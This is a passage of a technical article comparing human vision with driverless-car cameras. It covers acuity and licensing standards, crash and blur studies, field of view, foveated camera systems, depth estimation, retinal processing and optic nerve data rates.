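The eye can judge some positions far more finely than it can resolve detail, an ability called hyperacuity. Lagunas, Domínguez and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human Eye Visual Hyperacuity* that people can resolve details of about one arcminute, but notice when two line segments are misaligned by only a few arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute). That offset is much smaller than the spacing between cones.

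Lagunas and colleagues suggest that diffraction, the slight spreading of light as it passes through the pupil, helps by sending light from each point to several cones. To test this in a simulation, they blurred a picture in a known way, kept one sample in a hundred, and used their knowledge of the blur to sharpen the result. Edges came out much clearer than in the blurred samples, but the finest detail could not be recovered. The simulation shows that the method can work in software, but not that the retina or brain uses it.

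They also argue, too strongly, that an ordinary image sensor could not achieve hyperacuity because each of its pixels records a separate point. Suppose an edge between black and white crosses a pixel that would hold 10,000 electrons if it were all white. If the pixel holds 3,000, white covers about 30 per cent of it. Photon noise is √3,000, or about 55 electrons, so the edge's position is uncertain by roughly half a per cent of the pixel's width. In a camera with 24 pixels per degree, that is less than one arcsecond. Lens blur, vibration and calibration errors make a real camera less precise, but it can still locate a lane marking to within a fraction of a pixel.

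Telling a 3 from an 8 on a distant speed-limit sign requires separating details that lie close together, and hyperacuity does not help a camera or a person do that. The eye's optics usually limit this kind of resolution. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* describes an experiment in which researchers corrected the eye's blur while 16 people judged which way a letter E was facing. The participants' thresholds were between 20.6 and 28.5 arcseconds, better than 20/10 and finer than the spacing of their cones would suggest.

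### What licensing authorities require

According to the California DMV, the state's standard is 20/40 with both eyes together, 20/40 in one eye and at least 20/70 in the other, with or without glasses. A vision specialist examines applicants who fail, and the DMV may then arrange a driving test to find out whether they can compensate. People with 20/200 or worse may not get a driving test.

In 2026, the California DMV proposed a rule that would limit drivers to daylight if their acuity with both eyes is worse than 20/50. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* cites specialists it consulted, who reported that drivers with 20/50 vision have trouble at night seeing low-contrast objects and responding to hazards. Night driving also requires making out road edges and uneven surfaces, which the DMV considers impossible with 20/50 vision. Drivers could have the restriction lifted if a specialist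 recommends it and they pass a night-time driving test.

A five-megapixel camera with a 120-degree view is at this threshold, but the DMV's reasoning does not directly apply to it. Drivers take the test with their glasses on, so those who still score 20/50 often have an eye disease. Cataracts, for example, blur detail, but they also reduce contrast and worsen glare. A camera with a wide lens has coarse pixels but may have normal contrast.

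Standards elsewhere are similar. The European Union's minimum is also equivalent to 20/40, according to *Individuals with severe visual field loss from stroke and glaucoma*. In Britain, drivers must read a number plate from 20 metres, or slightly further for older plates. Young (2011) reports in *Driving Blind* that this is geometrically equivalent to about 20/50. He also cites a study in which more than a quarter of people with 20/30 vision failed the test, while a third of those with 20/40 passed. For a camera with 24 pixels per degree, letters on the plate would be about five pixels tall, roughly the minimum for reading them.

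Such standards began as expert judgement. Wilkinson and Shahid's *Uniform Vision Standards for Driving* traces the American ones to a medical committee that in 1925 recommended 20/50 in the better eye. A second report raised this to 20/40 in 1937, but acknowledged that a fixed standard was hard to define because safety also depends on aptitude, experience and general fitness.

Road signs are designed for drivers with sharper vision than a licence requires. Young found that designers assume drivers have between about 20/30 and 20/23 vision, which corresponds to 40 to 52 pixels per degree. A camera with 24 pixels per degree would have to be at about half the distance to read the same sign.

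### Acuity and crash records

Crash studies offer little evidence that sharp sight is essential to safe driving. Owsley and McGwin's review, *Vision impairment and driving* (1999), found only a weak relationship between acuity and crashes, and a stronger one for peripheral vision. Later findings have mostly been similar. *A prospective population based study of the role of visual impairment* (2007) found that glare sensitivity and visual field loss predicted crashes among older drivers, but acuity did not.

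Some studies have found a link between poor acuity and crashes. Young describes a 1976 study of nearly 14,000 drivers in which the quarter with the worst acuity were about twice as likely as the half with the best to report three or more accidents in the previous year. But age can produce such a pattern, since older drivers tend to have worse eyesight along with other impairments. In very large samples, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. *Assessing visual function older driver* reports that visual deficits explain less than 5 per cent of the variation in crashes.

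Crash records provide little evidence of how drivers with poor acuity would perform, because licensing keeps most such people off the road. For example, the Iranian study *Abnormal Visual Function* compared 281 drivers who had caused accidents with 204 who had been hit by someone else, and found no significant difference in acuity without glasses. Both groups averaged about 20/22, so the study could not show how drivers with 20/60 acuity would perform.

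People with poor sight also change how they drive. The California DMV (2020) found that the relationship between vision scores and crashes varied with age, general visual ability and how much drivers restricted their driving. Someone with poor sight who avoids driving at night or on motorways may have a clean record because of that caution. A robotaxi with low-resolution cameras would restrict its driving in this way only if its developer programmed it to.

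### Driving with blurred vision

Experiments avoid these problems by blurring the sight of healthy drivers. Higgins and Wood, whose work Young reviews, had 24 people drive a 5-kilometre closed circuit wearing goggles with blurring lenses. The drivers had to read signs, avoid foam blocks, judge gaps and steer through a slalom. The table adds the equivalent number of pixels per degree.

| Acuity | Equivalent pixels per degree | Result |
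|---|---|---|
| 20/15 (no added blur) | 80 | Average speed about 52 km/h |
| 20/40 | 30 | Drivers became worse at avoiding the foam blocks |
| 20/100 | 12 | Drivers began to recognise fewer signs |
| 20/200 | 6 | Speed fell to about 41 km/h, but slalom steering and gap judgement were no worse |

Acuity accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in sign reading and hazard avoidance. Drivers slowed down as their sight got worse, but Higgins and Wood judged that they did not slow down enough.

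Other experiments also found that blur affects steering less than spotting things. In Young's simulator study of 19 people, blur did not worsen steering or speed control overall, but drivers missed more signs and left the road more often, even at the legal minimum acuity. In *Differential effects of refractive blur on day and nighttime driving performance*, Wood, Collins and colleagues (2014) had 12 young adults drive a closed road by day and by night with three strengths of blurring lens. Blur did more harm at night, when even the weakest lens, half a dioptre, measurably affected some tasks. Many people with a slightly outdated glasses prescription have that much blur.

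Motion can partly make up for missing detail. In *With Motion Perception, Good Visual Acuity May Not Be Necessary for Driving*, Moharrer, Tang and Luo (2020) showed people road scenes as video or still frames, with and without a filter that reduced their acuity to about 20/120. They concluded that people who can see motion may not need good acuity to detect hazards. Participants watched a screen and did not have to steer or brake, so the study did not test whether they could avoid the hazards.

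None of these experiments measured crashes on public roads. *Evaluation of Functional Impacts of Vision Impairment*, a 2026 review by Wood, Black and colleagues, notes that researchers have not yet studied how blur affects driving on open roads or crash risk.

These results suggest that a single acuity figure should not be used as the minimum for every camera on a car. Six pixels per degree may be enough to follow a lane, but the results with foam blocks suggest that 30 is too few for a person to avoid small obstacles as well as they normally would. It is uncertain how well these findings apply to cameras, because a neural network trained on coarse images may recognise more in them than a driver who has just put on blurring goggles.

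A developer can instead work out the pixels needed for each task. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a car that reacts in half a second needs 63 metres to stop. At that distance, a piece of debris 15 centimetres high covers 11 pixels in the 35-degree camera and only 3 in the 120-degree one, so the car has to rely on the narrow camera to detect it.

At a junction, a car may have to rely on its wide side cameras to detect approaching traffic. If it needs 6 seconds to pull out onto a road where traffic travels at 100 km/h, it must detect a motorcycle 167 metres away. At 24 pixels per degree, a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide would be fewer than 7 pixels wide in the image. At Krafcik's 20/70 figure, it would be fewer than 5.

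## Field of view, gaze and depth

A driver waiting at that junction who looks straight at the motorcycle sees it sharply but sees little of the traffic coming from the other side. A car with a camera on each side captures the motorcycle in less detail but covers both directions at once.

"Field of view" can mean four different things when people apply it to a driver:

- The visual field is everything a person can detect without moving the eyes or head. With both eyes it is a little over 200 degrees wide.
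- The binocular field, about 120 degrees wide, is the part that both eyes see.
- The useful field of view is the area from which a person takes in information at a glance. Researchers often put its edge at about 15 degrees from the point of gaze.
- The widest field is everything a driver can see by moving the eyes and head and using the mirrors. It takes in most of the surroundings, but never all at once.

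Each eye sees about 107 degrees to its own side, so the two together cover a visual field of about 214 degrees. Many textbooks give 180 degrees. Strasburger, Rentschler and Jüttner gave the same figure in their much-cited review, *Peripheral vision and pattern recognition*, but withdrew it in a 2024 correction. They suspect the lower figure spread in the 1980s because the bowl-shaped instruments that clinics use to map the field stop at 90 degrees.

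Licensing authorities ask for much less. The European Union requires a field at least 120 degrees wide that reaches 50 degrees to each side and has no gaps near the centre. Limits vary among American states, and some states have none. One healthy eye covers about 160 degrees, so people with a single working eye can meet the European standard and may drive ordinary cars once they have adapted.

A ring of fixed cameras covers 360 degrees all the time. *Vision-based Driver Assistance Systems* (Horgan, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement for parking as four fisheye cameras, each with a view of more than 160 degrees, in the front grille, under the two door mirrors and at the boot. A separate camera behind the windscreen, with a view of less than 60 degrees, faces the road ahead.

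### How sharpness falls away from the gaze

People see fine detail only where they are looking. Ashraf and colleagues found that observers resolved stripes at 94 pixels per degree when looking straight at them, but at about 41 pixels per degree when the stripes were 10 degrees from the point of gaze, and 22 when they were 20 degrees away.

Recognising a shape among others is harder than detecting stripes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina*, asked 35 young adults which way a letter E surrounded by other marks was facing. Their median acuity was about 20/50 at 2.5 degrees from the centre of gaze and 20/320 at 15 degrees, equivalent to 24 and 4 pixels per degree.

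In peripheral vision, neighbouring objects make each other harder to identify, an effect called crowding. A rule of thumb known as Bouma's law is that this interference extends to about half the object's angle from the gaze. A cyclist 10 degrees to the side is therefore harder to recognise when parked cars or signs are within about 5 degrees. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, argues that crowding limits recognition more than acuity does, and criticises licensing rules for relying heavily on acuity. Crowding arises in the brain's cortex, so an image sensor has no equivalent.

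The five-megapixel camera with a 120-degree view has 24 pixels per degree across the whole picture. The eye is sharper than this camera only within 2.5 degrees of the gaze by Yu and colleagues' measure, or out to nearly 20 degrees by Ashraf and colleagues'. By either measure, the camera resolves finer detail than the eye over most of the view, although the driver can turn the sharpest part of their vision towards whatever seems important.

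### The cost of seeing everything sharply

A camera system with 20/20 resolution in every direction, from 30 degrees below the horizon to 30 degrees above it, would need

(360 × 60) × (60 × 60) = 21,600 × 3,600, or about 78 million pixels

At 30 frames a second, that is 2.3 billion pixel values per second. Matching the sharpest human sight over the whole visual field takes even more pixels. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* puts the requirement at about 14,400 by 24,000, or 346 million, in each frame.

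Manufacturers can already build sensors with that many pixels in total. If all 13 of Waymo's cameras use its 17-megapixel sensor, together they record 221 million pixels. Processing that many pixels is harder, because many current networks divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other. Doubling the image's width and height gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons. With patches 16 pixels square, the 78-million-pixel view would need about 92 billion comparisons for each frame, repeated in each of the network's layers.

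In *FOVI*, Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) estimate that seeing the whole field as sharply as the centre would also require a primary visual cortex 1.2 metres long, about 25 times its actual length. A cortex of normal size could provide that sharpness only across a field 3 degrees wide.

The eye sees sharply only through the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so a driver sees only one thing sharply at a time. The fovea takes up 1 per cent or less of the retina, but about half of the visual cortex processes its signals. The eye redirects the fovea several times a second in quick jumps called saccades, and the brain briefly suppresses vision during each jump. Peripheral vision, though blurred, helps the brain choose where to look next.

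### Machines with a sharp centre

The simplest machine version of the fovea is a narrow-angle camera beside wide-angle ones. The narrow-angle camera always points ahead, which suits a straight motorway but not a junction.

*Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (Xiao, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera whose sharp region moves. The prototype's 200-megapixel sensor outputs a coarse picture of the whole scene and a sharp picture of one region, 6.25 per cent of the sensor's area. Software finds candidate objects in the coarse picture, predicts where they will be in the next frames and chooses one to read out in full.

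They tested the method on road text by simulating it on recorded driving videos, with an eighth of the original pixels.

| How the pixels were used | Text correctly read |
|---|---|
| All pixels | 33.3% |
| Sharp region that moves | 26.4% |
| Full pictures, but fewer of them | 24.8% |
| Every picture shrunk evenly | 6.7% |

Moving the sharp region worked far better than shrinking every picture, but only slightly better than taking fewer pictures. With the region fixed at the centre, the system kept less than 4 per cent of its full-resolution performance, because signs and lettering rarely appear there. A fixed narrow camera is therefore a poor substitute for gaze when the task is reading signs. The moving region has a weakness with sudden events, because the software has to predict where to look before they happen.

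Other researchers record the whole scene and magnify part of it afterwards. *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for self-driving lorries, which need 150 to 200 metres to stop from motorway speed. The network uses a small copy of the image to estimate where distant objects are, then stretches that part of the full image and squeezes the rest. On a detection score from 0 to 1, the complete system reached 0.326 for objects beyond 250 metres, compared with 0.185 for the best earlier method.

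Magnification accounts for little of that gain, and a change in training contributed far more. When Ewen and colleagues added magnification to an otherwise identical network, the score beyond 250 metres rose from 0.29 to 0.33, but the score within 50 metres fell from 0.69 to 0.61. For a car in town, where the nearest objects are usually the most urgent, the loss at close range would outweigh the improvement at long range.

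Blauch and colleagues imitated the eye more closely by sampling images densely at the centre of gaze and more sparsely towards the edges. A large network named the main object in photographs correctly 84.4 per cent of the time with this input and 87.1 per cent with the full image. The eye-like input required about a thirteenth of the pixels and a third of the computation. In a smaller network, however, it scored 70.0 per cent and an evenly shrunken image scored 69.3 per cent, so the arrangement of the pixels made little difference. Naming one object in a photograph is also much easier than finding several in traffic.

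Developers can also compress the images after the cameras record them. *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (Ivanovic, Saltori and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that cut the number of units a driving network had to process by up to 72 per cent without making its planned paths less accurate. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact encoder trained on 20,000 hours of driving. It processed 2.2 times as much input as existing methods in the same time and led to better driving.

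One method uses other sensors to direct the cameras' "gaze". The system in *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026) uses lidar and radar to select 10 or 25 per cent of the image patches before the vision network runs. It planned better than a version that processed every patch, which needed 6.6 times as much computation. Its patches are too coarse to show turn signals, and it would not work in a camera-only car.

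### What drivers notice at the edge of their sight

In *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022) reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying, and found that drivers can steer by peripheral vision alone and use it to monitor road edges and signs. They call it a misconception that people perceive nothing outside a useful field of 15 degrees. How much someone perceives in peripheral vision depends on age, experience, distraction and what else they are doing.

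The useful field of view test measures attention as much as sight. Shapes appear briefly on a screen, and the person has to identify the one at the centre. In the harder parts, they also have to locate another towards the edge, sometimes among distractors. According to *Validation of a computerized driving simulator test of cognitive abilities*, older drivers with poor results are 2.2 times as likely to crash over the next three years. *Different deployments of attentional breadth selectively predict UFOV task performance* cites three meta-analyses that found the test consistently predicts driving performance.

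In *A Portable Platform for Evaluation of Visual Performance in Glaucoma Patients*, however, the divided-attention part of the test did not significantly predict collisions among 114 drivers. This is weak evidence against the test, because only 10 of the drivers had crashed and the result was still compatible with a doubling of the odds for drivers with clearly slower scores.

The evidence on gaps in the visual field is more mixed. *The association between road traffic accidents and visual functions* describes a study of drivers with glaucoma, an eye disease that often destroys side vision first. In that study, severe defects in the worse eye were associated with about four times the odds of a crash. But Wood and colleagues found that some studies of crash records show a higher risk for drivers with glaucoma than for other drivers, while others show a similar or lower risk.

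Eye movements may explain part of the disagreement. Wood and colleagues describe drivers who compensate for a missing area of vision by scanning more. In one large group of people with hemianopia (the loss of half the visual field, usually after a stroke), 65 per cent passed a driving assessment. Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott (2026), in *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults*, also point to such scanning, but cite several studies that link field loss to crashes. A fixed camera cannot scan, so its designer has to avoid gaps in the field of view.

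### Looking at a motorcycle and missing it

Drivers can also miss something they have looked at. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, put drivers in a real car inside a simulator dome and had them approach a crossroads with one vehicle coming from each side. In the first of three experiments, the screen sometimes went blank as the 30 drivers arrived, and they had to say what had been coming. They failed to report 16 per cent of motorcycles (14 of 90) but only 1 per cent of cars (4 of 360).

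The later experiments tested drivers as they pulled out, some into dangerously small gaps. Across all three experiments, drivers missed 13 to 18 per cent of motorcycles, often after looking directly at them. Drivers who looked for longer were just as likely to miss them. Drivers were more likely to miss a motorcycle if they had moved their heads several times since looking at it. Robbins and colleagues therefore suggest that these drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it. This is plausible, but the experiments cannot rule out that some drivers never properly noticed it.

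A ring of cameras does not have to look back and forth, because it records both directions in every frame. Software can also keep a detected motorcycle in memory for as long as the developer chooses, but it must first detect the motorcycle, which is hard when only a few pixels cover it.

### Pillars, dirt and hedges

According to *The illusion of absence*, car drivers often report after a crash that the other road user seemed to appear out of nowhere. A roof pillar can produce this experience, though drivers also have a reason to claim it when they might be blamed.

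A windscreen pillar 10 centimetres wide and 70 centimetres from the driver's eyes hides a strip 5.7 metres wide from each eye at a distance of 40 metres. The eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so each sees part of what the pillar hides from the other, and only about 2.1 metres is hidden from both. That is still enough to hide a motorcycle. If the car and a motorcycle are on a collision course at steady speeds, the motorcycle stays at a constant angle from the driver, so it can remain behind the pillar until just before the collision.

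A driver can prevent this by leaning, since moving the head 10 centimetres sideways shifts the hidden strip by 5.6 metres at that distance. Leaning matters more for one-eyed drivers, who cannot see any of the 5.7 metres. To see behind the car, drivers rely on mirrors, which leave gaps beside the rear doors and do not show a small child close to the bumper.

Cameras outside the body have no pillars in the way, but they still have blind spots. If a windscreen camera is 1.4 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 0.9 metres high and 2 metres ahead of it, the camera cannot see the first 3.6 metres of road in front of the car. A bumper camera can cover this area, but it is more exposed to spray and mud. A splash of mud 5 millimetres wide on a windscreen covers less than half a degree of a driver's view, but it can block nearly everything if it lands directly over a camera's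 4-millimetre lens opening.

At junctions, a camera's position can matter more than its resolution. Suppose a hedge ends 3 metres to the side of a waiting car, and traffic passes 3 metres beyond the end of the hedge. A viewer who is still a distance *a* behind the line of the hedge can see along the main road for

sight distance = 3 × (*a* + 3) / *a*

The driver's eyes are 2 metres behind the front bumper, so they are still half a metre behind the hedge line when the bumper is 1.5 metres past it.

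| Viewer | Distance behind the hedge line | Sight distance |
|---|---|---|
| Camera in the door pillar | 0.8 m | 14 m |
| Driver sitting normally | 0.5 m | 21 m |
| Driver leaning forward 30 cm | 0.2 m | 48 m |

Leaning forward more than doubles how far the driver can see, but the door-pillar camera is fixed, so the whole car has to creep forward. To see the motorcycle 167 metres away in the earlier example, the camera must be almost level with the hedge, which puts the bumper within about 75 centimetres of the motorcycle's path.

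A camera at the front corner of the car would see past the hedge before any driver could. It has to face sideways or have a view of nearly 180 degrees, because distant traffic on the crossing road is almost at right angles to the direction the car is facing. A forward-facing lens with a view of 160 degrees would miss that traffic.

### Judging distance from images

An image records the direction of each object but not its distance. People and cameras can infer distance in three main ways.

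The first is stereo vision, which compares views from two positions. A nearby object shifts more between the views than a distant one. Because the shift shrinks as distance grows, a small error in measuring it matters more for distant objects:

distance error = distance² × angular error / separation

The angular error is in radians. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could detect a shift of 20 arcseconds at the point of gaze. The table compares this with two cameras 30 centimetres apart, each with 48 pixels per degree, whose images are matched to within a quarter of a pixel.

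| Distance | Error, two eyes | Error, two cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.15 m | 0.03 m |
| 50 m | 3.7 m | 0.8 m |
| 100 m | 15 m | 3 m |
| 200 m | 60 m | 12 m |

Stereo vision helps a driver park but is of little use for judging a gap in fast traffic, which is one reason people with one eye can drive. It works well only near the point of gaze. In a study that Yu and colleagues cite, the smallest detectable shift was nearly ten times larger at 6 degrees from that point than at the point itself. A camera pair has no such decline, but Horgan and colleagues note that it costs more than a single camera and measures depth only where the two views overlap.

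The second method uses motion. At 80 km/h, a car moves 74 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second, so a single camera gets views from positions much further apart than two eyes are. This works best for objects to the side. A parked car 50 metres directly to the side shifts by about 20 pixels between frames in a camera with 24 pixels per degree. A pedestrian 50 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to one side shifts by about one pixel in a camera with 48 pixels per degree, and an object directly ahead does not shift. If the object is moving too, the software has to separate its motion from the car's.

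An object straight ahead grows in the image as it gets closer, and how fast it grows shows the time left before a collision, even if its distance is unknown. If a car's image widens from 100 to 104 pixels in a tenth of a second, and the speeds stay the same, a collision is 2.5 seconds away.

The third method relies on known size. If software recognises an adult pedestrian and assumes a height of 1.7 metres, it can calculate the distance from the pedestrian's height in the image. Ewen and colleagues estimated distances this way for their most remote objects, which were too far for lidar and radar to measure reliably. But if the software mistook a child 1.2 metres tall for an adult, it would estimate the child's distance as 42 metres when it was really 30. People make a similar mistake. Robbins and colleagues describe research showing that drivers expect smaller vehicles to arrive later than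 larger ones, which may lead them to pull out too close in front of motorcycles.

Lidar calculates distance from a pulse's travel time, without having to recognise anything:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A reflection from 100 metres away returns after 667 nanoseconds. A timing error of 0.1 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1.5 centimetres, whether the object is 10 metres away or 200.

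Lidar works less well at long range because fewer pulses hit the object and less light comes back. If the pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, about 110 hit a pedestrian at 50 metres, but only 4 or 5 at 250 metres. The five-megapixel camera with the 35-degree lens would have about 300 pixels on the pedestrian at 250 metres. Ewen and colleagues therefore consider cameras the most practical way to detect objects at such distances, even though lidar measures nearer objects more precisely.

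## What the retina computes before the brain sees anything

The eye has about 95 receptors for every fibre of the optic nerve, so it cannot send the brain a separate value for each receptor, as a camera sends at least one number for every pixel. Much of what the retina sends describes differences in light rather than amounts of light.

### Many receptors, few fibres

Receptors share the optic nerve fibres very unevenly. In the fovea, a single cone drives one midget bipolar cell, which drives the centre of one midget ganglion cell's receptive field (Wandell, El Gamal and Girod, 2002, *Common Principles of Image Acquisition Systems and Biological Vision*). Far from the fovea, one ganglion cell can combine signals from hundreds of receptors, most of them rods.

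The optic nerve also carries several versions of the image at once. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (Kim, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 types of ganglion cell in macaque monkeys, whose retinas are much like ours. These types made up about 97 per cent of the ganglion cells in the region examined. Cells of one type generally cover the retina like tiles, so each type supplies its own picture of the visual field. Five types account for about 80 per cent of the cells, and the other types are sparse.

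### Gain control

Outdoor light varies far more than a ganglion cell's output, which ranges from zero to a few hundred impulses a second. The retina copes by gain control, which means that it amplifies signals less as the average light level rises. A standard formula for the response, as a share of its maximum, is

response = L / (L + L₀)

The retina's response, as a fraction of its maximum, can be modeled as L/(L + L₀), where L is the luminance and L₀ is the luminance that produces half the maximum response. Suppose L₀ settles at the luminance of the asphalt. In full sun, asphalt at 3,000 cd/m² gives a response of 0.5 and white paint at 25,000 cd/m² gives 0.89. If clouds make both surfaces ten times dimmer, a retina that kept the old L₀ would respond at only 0.09 and 0.45. Once L₀ falls to 300 cd/m², the responses return to 0.5 and 0.89, so the lane marking produces the same signal as before.

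In bright light, the smallest percentage difference in light that people can detect is about the same at every light level, a rule known as Weber's law. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…* that in dim light, contrast sensitivity grows with the square root of the light reaching the retina. Photon noise also grows with the square root of the light.

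A camera's exposure control does a similar job, but it usually adjusts the whole picture at once. The retina adjusts each region separately.

### Centre and surround

Most ganglion cells compare the light on a small central patch of the retina with the light on a larger area around it. Horizontal cells do much of this work by collecting signals from many cones and feeding back a signal that reduces each cone's output. The usual formula, given in *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection*, is a difference of two bell-shaped curves, or Gaussians:

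S(x) = k_c × exp(−x² / 2r_c²) − k_s × exp(−x² / 2r_s²)

S(x) is the effect on the cell of light at distance x from its middle. The strengths of the centre and surround are k_c and k_s, and their widths are r_c and r_s.

*Spatiotemporal summation of perimetric stimuli in healthy observers* uses values from macaques, in which the surround's peak is a hundredth of the centre's but the surround is 6.7 times as wide. Because the surround is wider in both directions, its total effect is 0.01 × 6.7², or about 0.45, times the centre's.

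Suppose a straight edge separates a dark area of luminance 1 from a bright area of luminance 2. A cell's response near the edge is the average light over its centre minus 0.45 times the average light over its surround. The table gives each cell's position in units of r_c, with negative numbers on the dark side.

| Position | Light over centre | Light over surround | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
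| −2 | 1.02 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| +2 | 1.98 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| +20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

When a cell lies just on the dark side of an edge, the bright area falls on its surround but hardly on its centre, so its response dips, while the response of a cell just on the bright side overshoots. These two responses differ by 0.85, compared with 0.55 for cells on opposite sides but far from the edge, so the edge stands out about one and a half times as strongly.

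A gradual change, such as the fading of a headlamp beam along the road, gets no such boost because the centre and surround receive the same average light. Uneven lighting therefore has less influence on the cell's response. The cell still responds to uniform light, at 55 per cent of the level it would reach without a surround, and responds in the same way to vertical and horizontal edges, so it is not a pure edge detector.

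### ON and OFF pathways

Many ganglion cells fire slowly when nothing changes, so they have little room to signal a decrease in light by firing less. The retina therefore uses both ON cells, which fire more when the centre of their receptive field becomes brighter than its surroundings, and OFF cells, which fire more when it becomes darker. The two pathways separate at the first connection, between the cones and the bipolar cells.

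A pedestrian lit by headlamps against a dark background mainly excites ON cells, while one silhouetted against a street-lit road mainly excites OFF cells. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) note in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* that in guinea pigs, OFF cells of one fast-responding type are twice as common as their ON counterparts. They connect this with evidence that natural scenes contain more dark contrasts than bright ones.

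### How a rabbit's retina detects direction

Some ganglion cells fire when an object moves one way across their part of the image and stay nearly silent when it moves the other way. In *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, Barlow and Levick (1965) investigated how these cells detect direction by recording single cells in rabbits' eyes with fine tungsten electrodes.

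In one experiment, researchers moved a black and white edge behind a slit and graded the response from 0 to 6 by listening to the impulses on a loudspeaker. One cell could distinguish the two directions of motion through a slit only 17 arcminutes wide, although it responded to light across several degrees. Across ten cells, the narrowest slit that worked ranged from 6 to 24 arcminutes. The area each cell covered therefore had to contain many small direction detectors.

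Barlow and Levick considered two ways to build a detector that responds to movement in only one direction. It could respond only when a delayed signal from one point coincides with a signal from the next. Or it could respond to every point unless a neighbouring point has just sent a blocking signal. In the second design, the blocking signal would arrive in time to suppress the response to movement in one direction, but too late to suppress the response to movement in the other.

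To decide between them, they lit two narrow slits 17 arcminutes apart and counted the impulses. Lit separately, the slits produced an average of 5.1 and 3.2 impulses, a total of 8.3. Lit one after the other, they produced 13.9 in the cell's preferred direction and only 1.6 in the opposite direction. If the cell had just lacked a boost in the opposite direction, it should still have fired about eight times, so something must have been suppressing it.

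Another test supported the same conclusion. A spot moving steadily in the non-preferred direction produced no impulses, but if the spot paused and then moved on, the cell fired. The block had evidently worn off during the pause.

The excess of 13.9 over 8.3 suggests some boosting as well. *Spatiotemporally Asymmetric Excitation Supports Mammalian Retinal Motion Sensitivity*, a later study in mice, concluded that one group of direction-selective cells uses both mechanisms. Barlow and Levick tentatively attributed the block to horizontal cells, but later researchers traced it to starburst amacrine cells, which lie deeper in the retina.

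### Most edge and motion detection happens in the cortex

For a long time, researchers could not find direction-selective cells in primate retinas. As late as 2022, the review *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* called their existence controversial. Popular accounts often apply findings from rabbits to people and describe the human retina as a detector of edges and motion.

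Kim and colleagues found one such type in macaques that year. They recorded from 26 of the cells, most of which strongly preferred one direction. The type makes up only about 1.5 per cent of the monkeys' ganglion cells, whereas similar cells make up about 12 per cent in non-primate mammals.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) identified a second type in *An ON-type direction-selective ganglion cell in primate retina*. It makes up about 2.5 per cent of macaque ganglion cells. When they applied a drug that blocks inhibition, the cells lost their preference for direction, as Barlow and Levick's explanation predicts. They also found likely counterparts in human retinas by looking for a protein that marks the cells in macaques. These make up 0.88 per cent of human ganglion cells. The macaque cells respond best to slow movement, about 1 degree a second, and probably help to keep the gaze steady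 as the whole scene drifts.

These findings show that motion processing starts in the primate retina, but on a small scale. *RetINaBox* recounts how Hubel and Wiesel, in the 1950s and 1960s, discovered cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges of a particular orientation, some of them only when the edge moves in one direction. Wandell and colleagues similarly describe the retina as signalling local contrast and the cortex as working out local orientation and motion. This account may still change, since *Optogenetic stimulation of single ganglion cells in the living primate fovea* (2025) argues that the retina does a surprising amount of processing that scientists had attributed to areas deeper in the brain, though few experiments have tested how the living brain uses it.

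### How much data the optic nerve carries

Engineers measure information in bits, each of which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Koch and colleagues estimated the optic nerve's information rate by showing guinea pig retinas films of natural motion, repeating each film 60 to 100 times. They treated differences in a cell's firing between repeats as noise and the remaining variation as information about the film.

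Cells transmitted 6 to 13 bits a second on average, depending on their type. Koch and colleagues summed these rates over about 100,000 fibres to get 875,000 bits a second. A human optic nerve has ten times as many fibres, so at the same rates it would carry nearly 9 million bits a second.

This treats the cells as independent, but neighbouring cells partly repeat each other, so they probably convey less distinct information than this. Other estimates vary widely. *The restless brain* gives a million bits a second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the nerve's capacity at 100 million bits a second or less, but they assumed that strong stimuli drive every cell at 50 impulses a second. The main cell types averaged only 3 to 8 in response to Koch and colleagues' films. Ganglion cells also fire more and convey more information when the surroundings are brighter,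 as Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018) found in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*.

Li and colleagues mention automotive sensors that record 8 megapixels 40 times a second. At 12 bits per pixel, the raw output of one camera is

8,000,000 × 40 × 12 = 3.8 billion bits a second

| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Cones of one eye, capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 1,600,000,000 |
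| Human optic nerve, capacity (Zheng and Meister) | up to 100,000,000 |
| Human optic nerve, scaled from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | about 9,000,000 |
| One 8-megapixel camera, raw | 3,800,000,000 |

The camera's output is over 400 times Koch and colleagues' figure but does not contain 400 times as much information. Raw data include noise, and neighbouring pixels and successive frames are mostly alike. Streaming services send films of about 8 megapixels per frame at roughly 15 to 25 million bits a second, close to the combined rate of two optic nerves.

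The optic nerve divides its traffic among many slow fibres partly because this saves energy, which matters far less in a car. Koch and colleagues calculated that sending 300 bits a second takes about 270 impulses through fibres that fire 40 times a second, but only 140 through fibres that fire 4 times a second.

### From light to response

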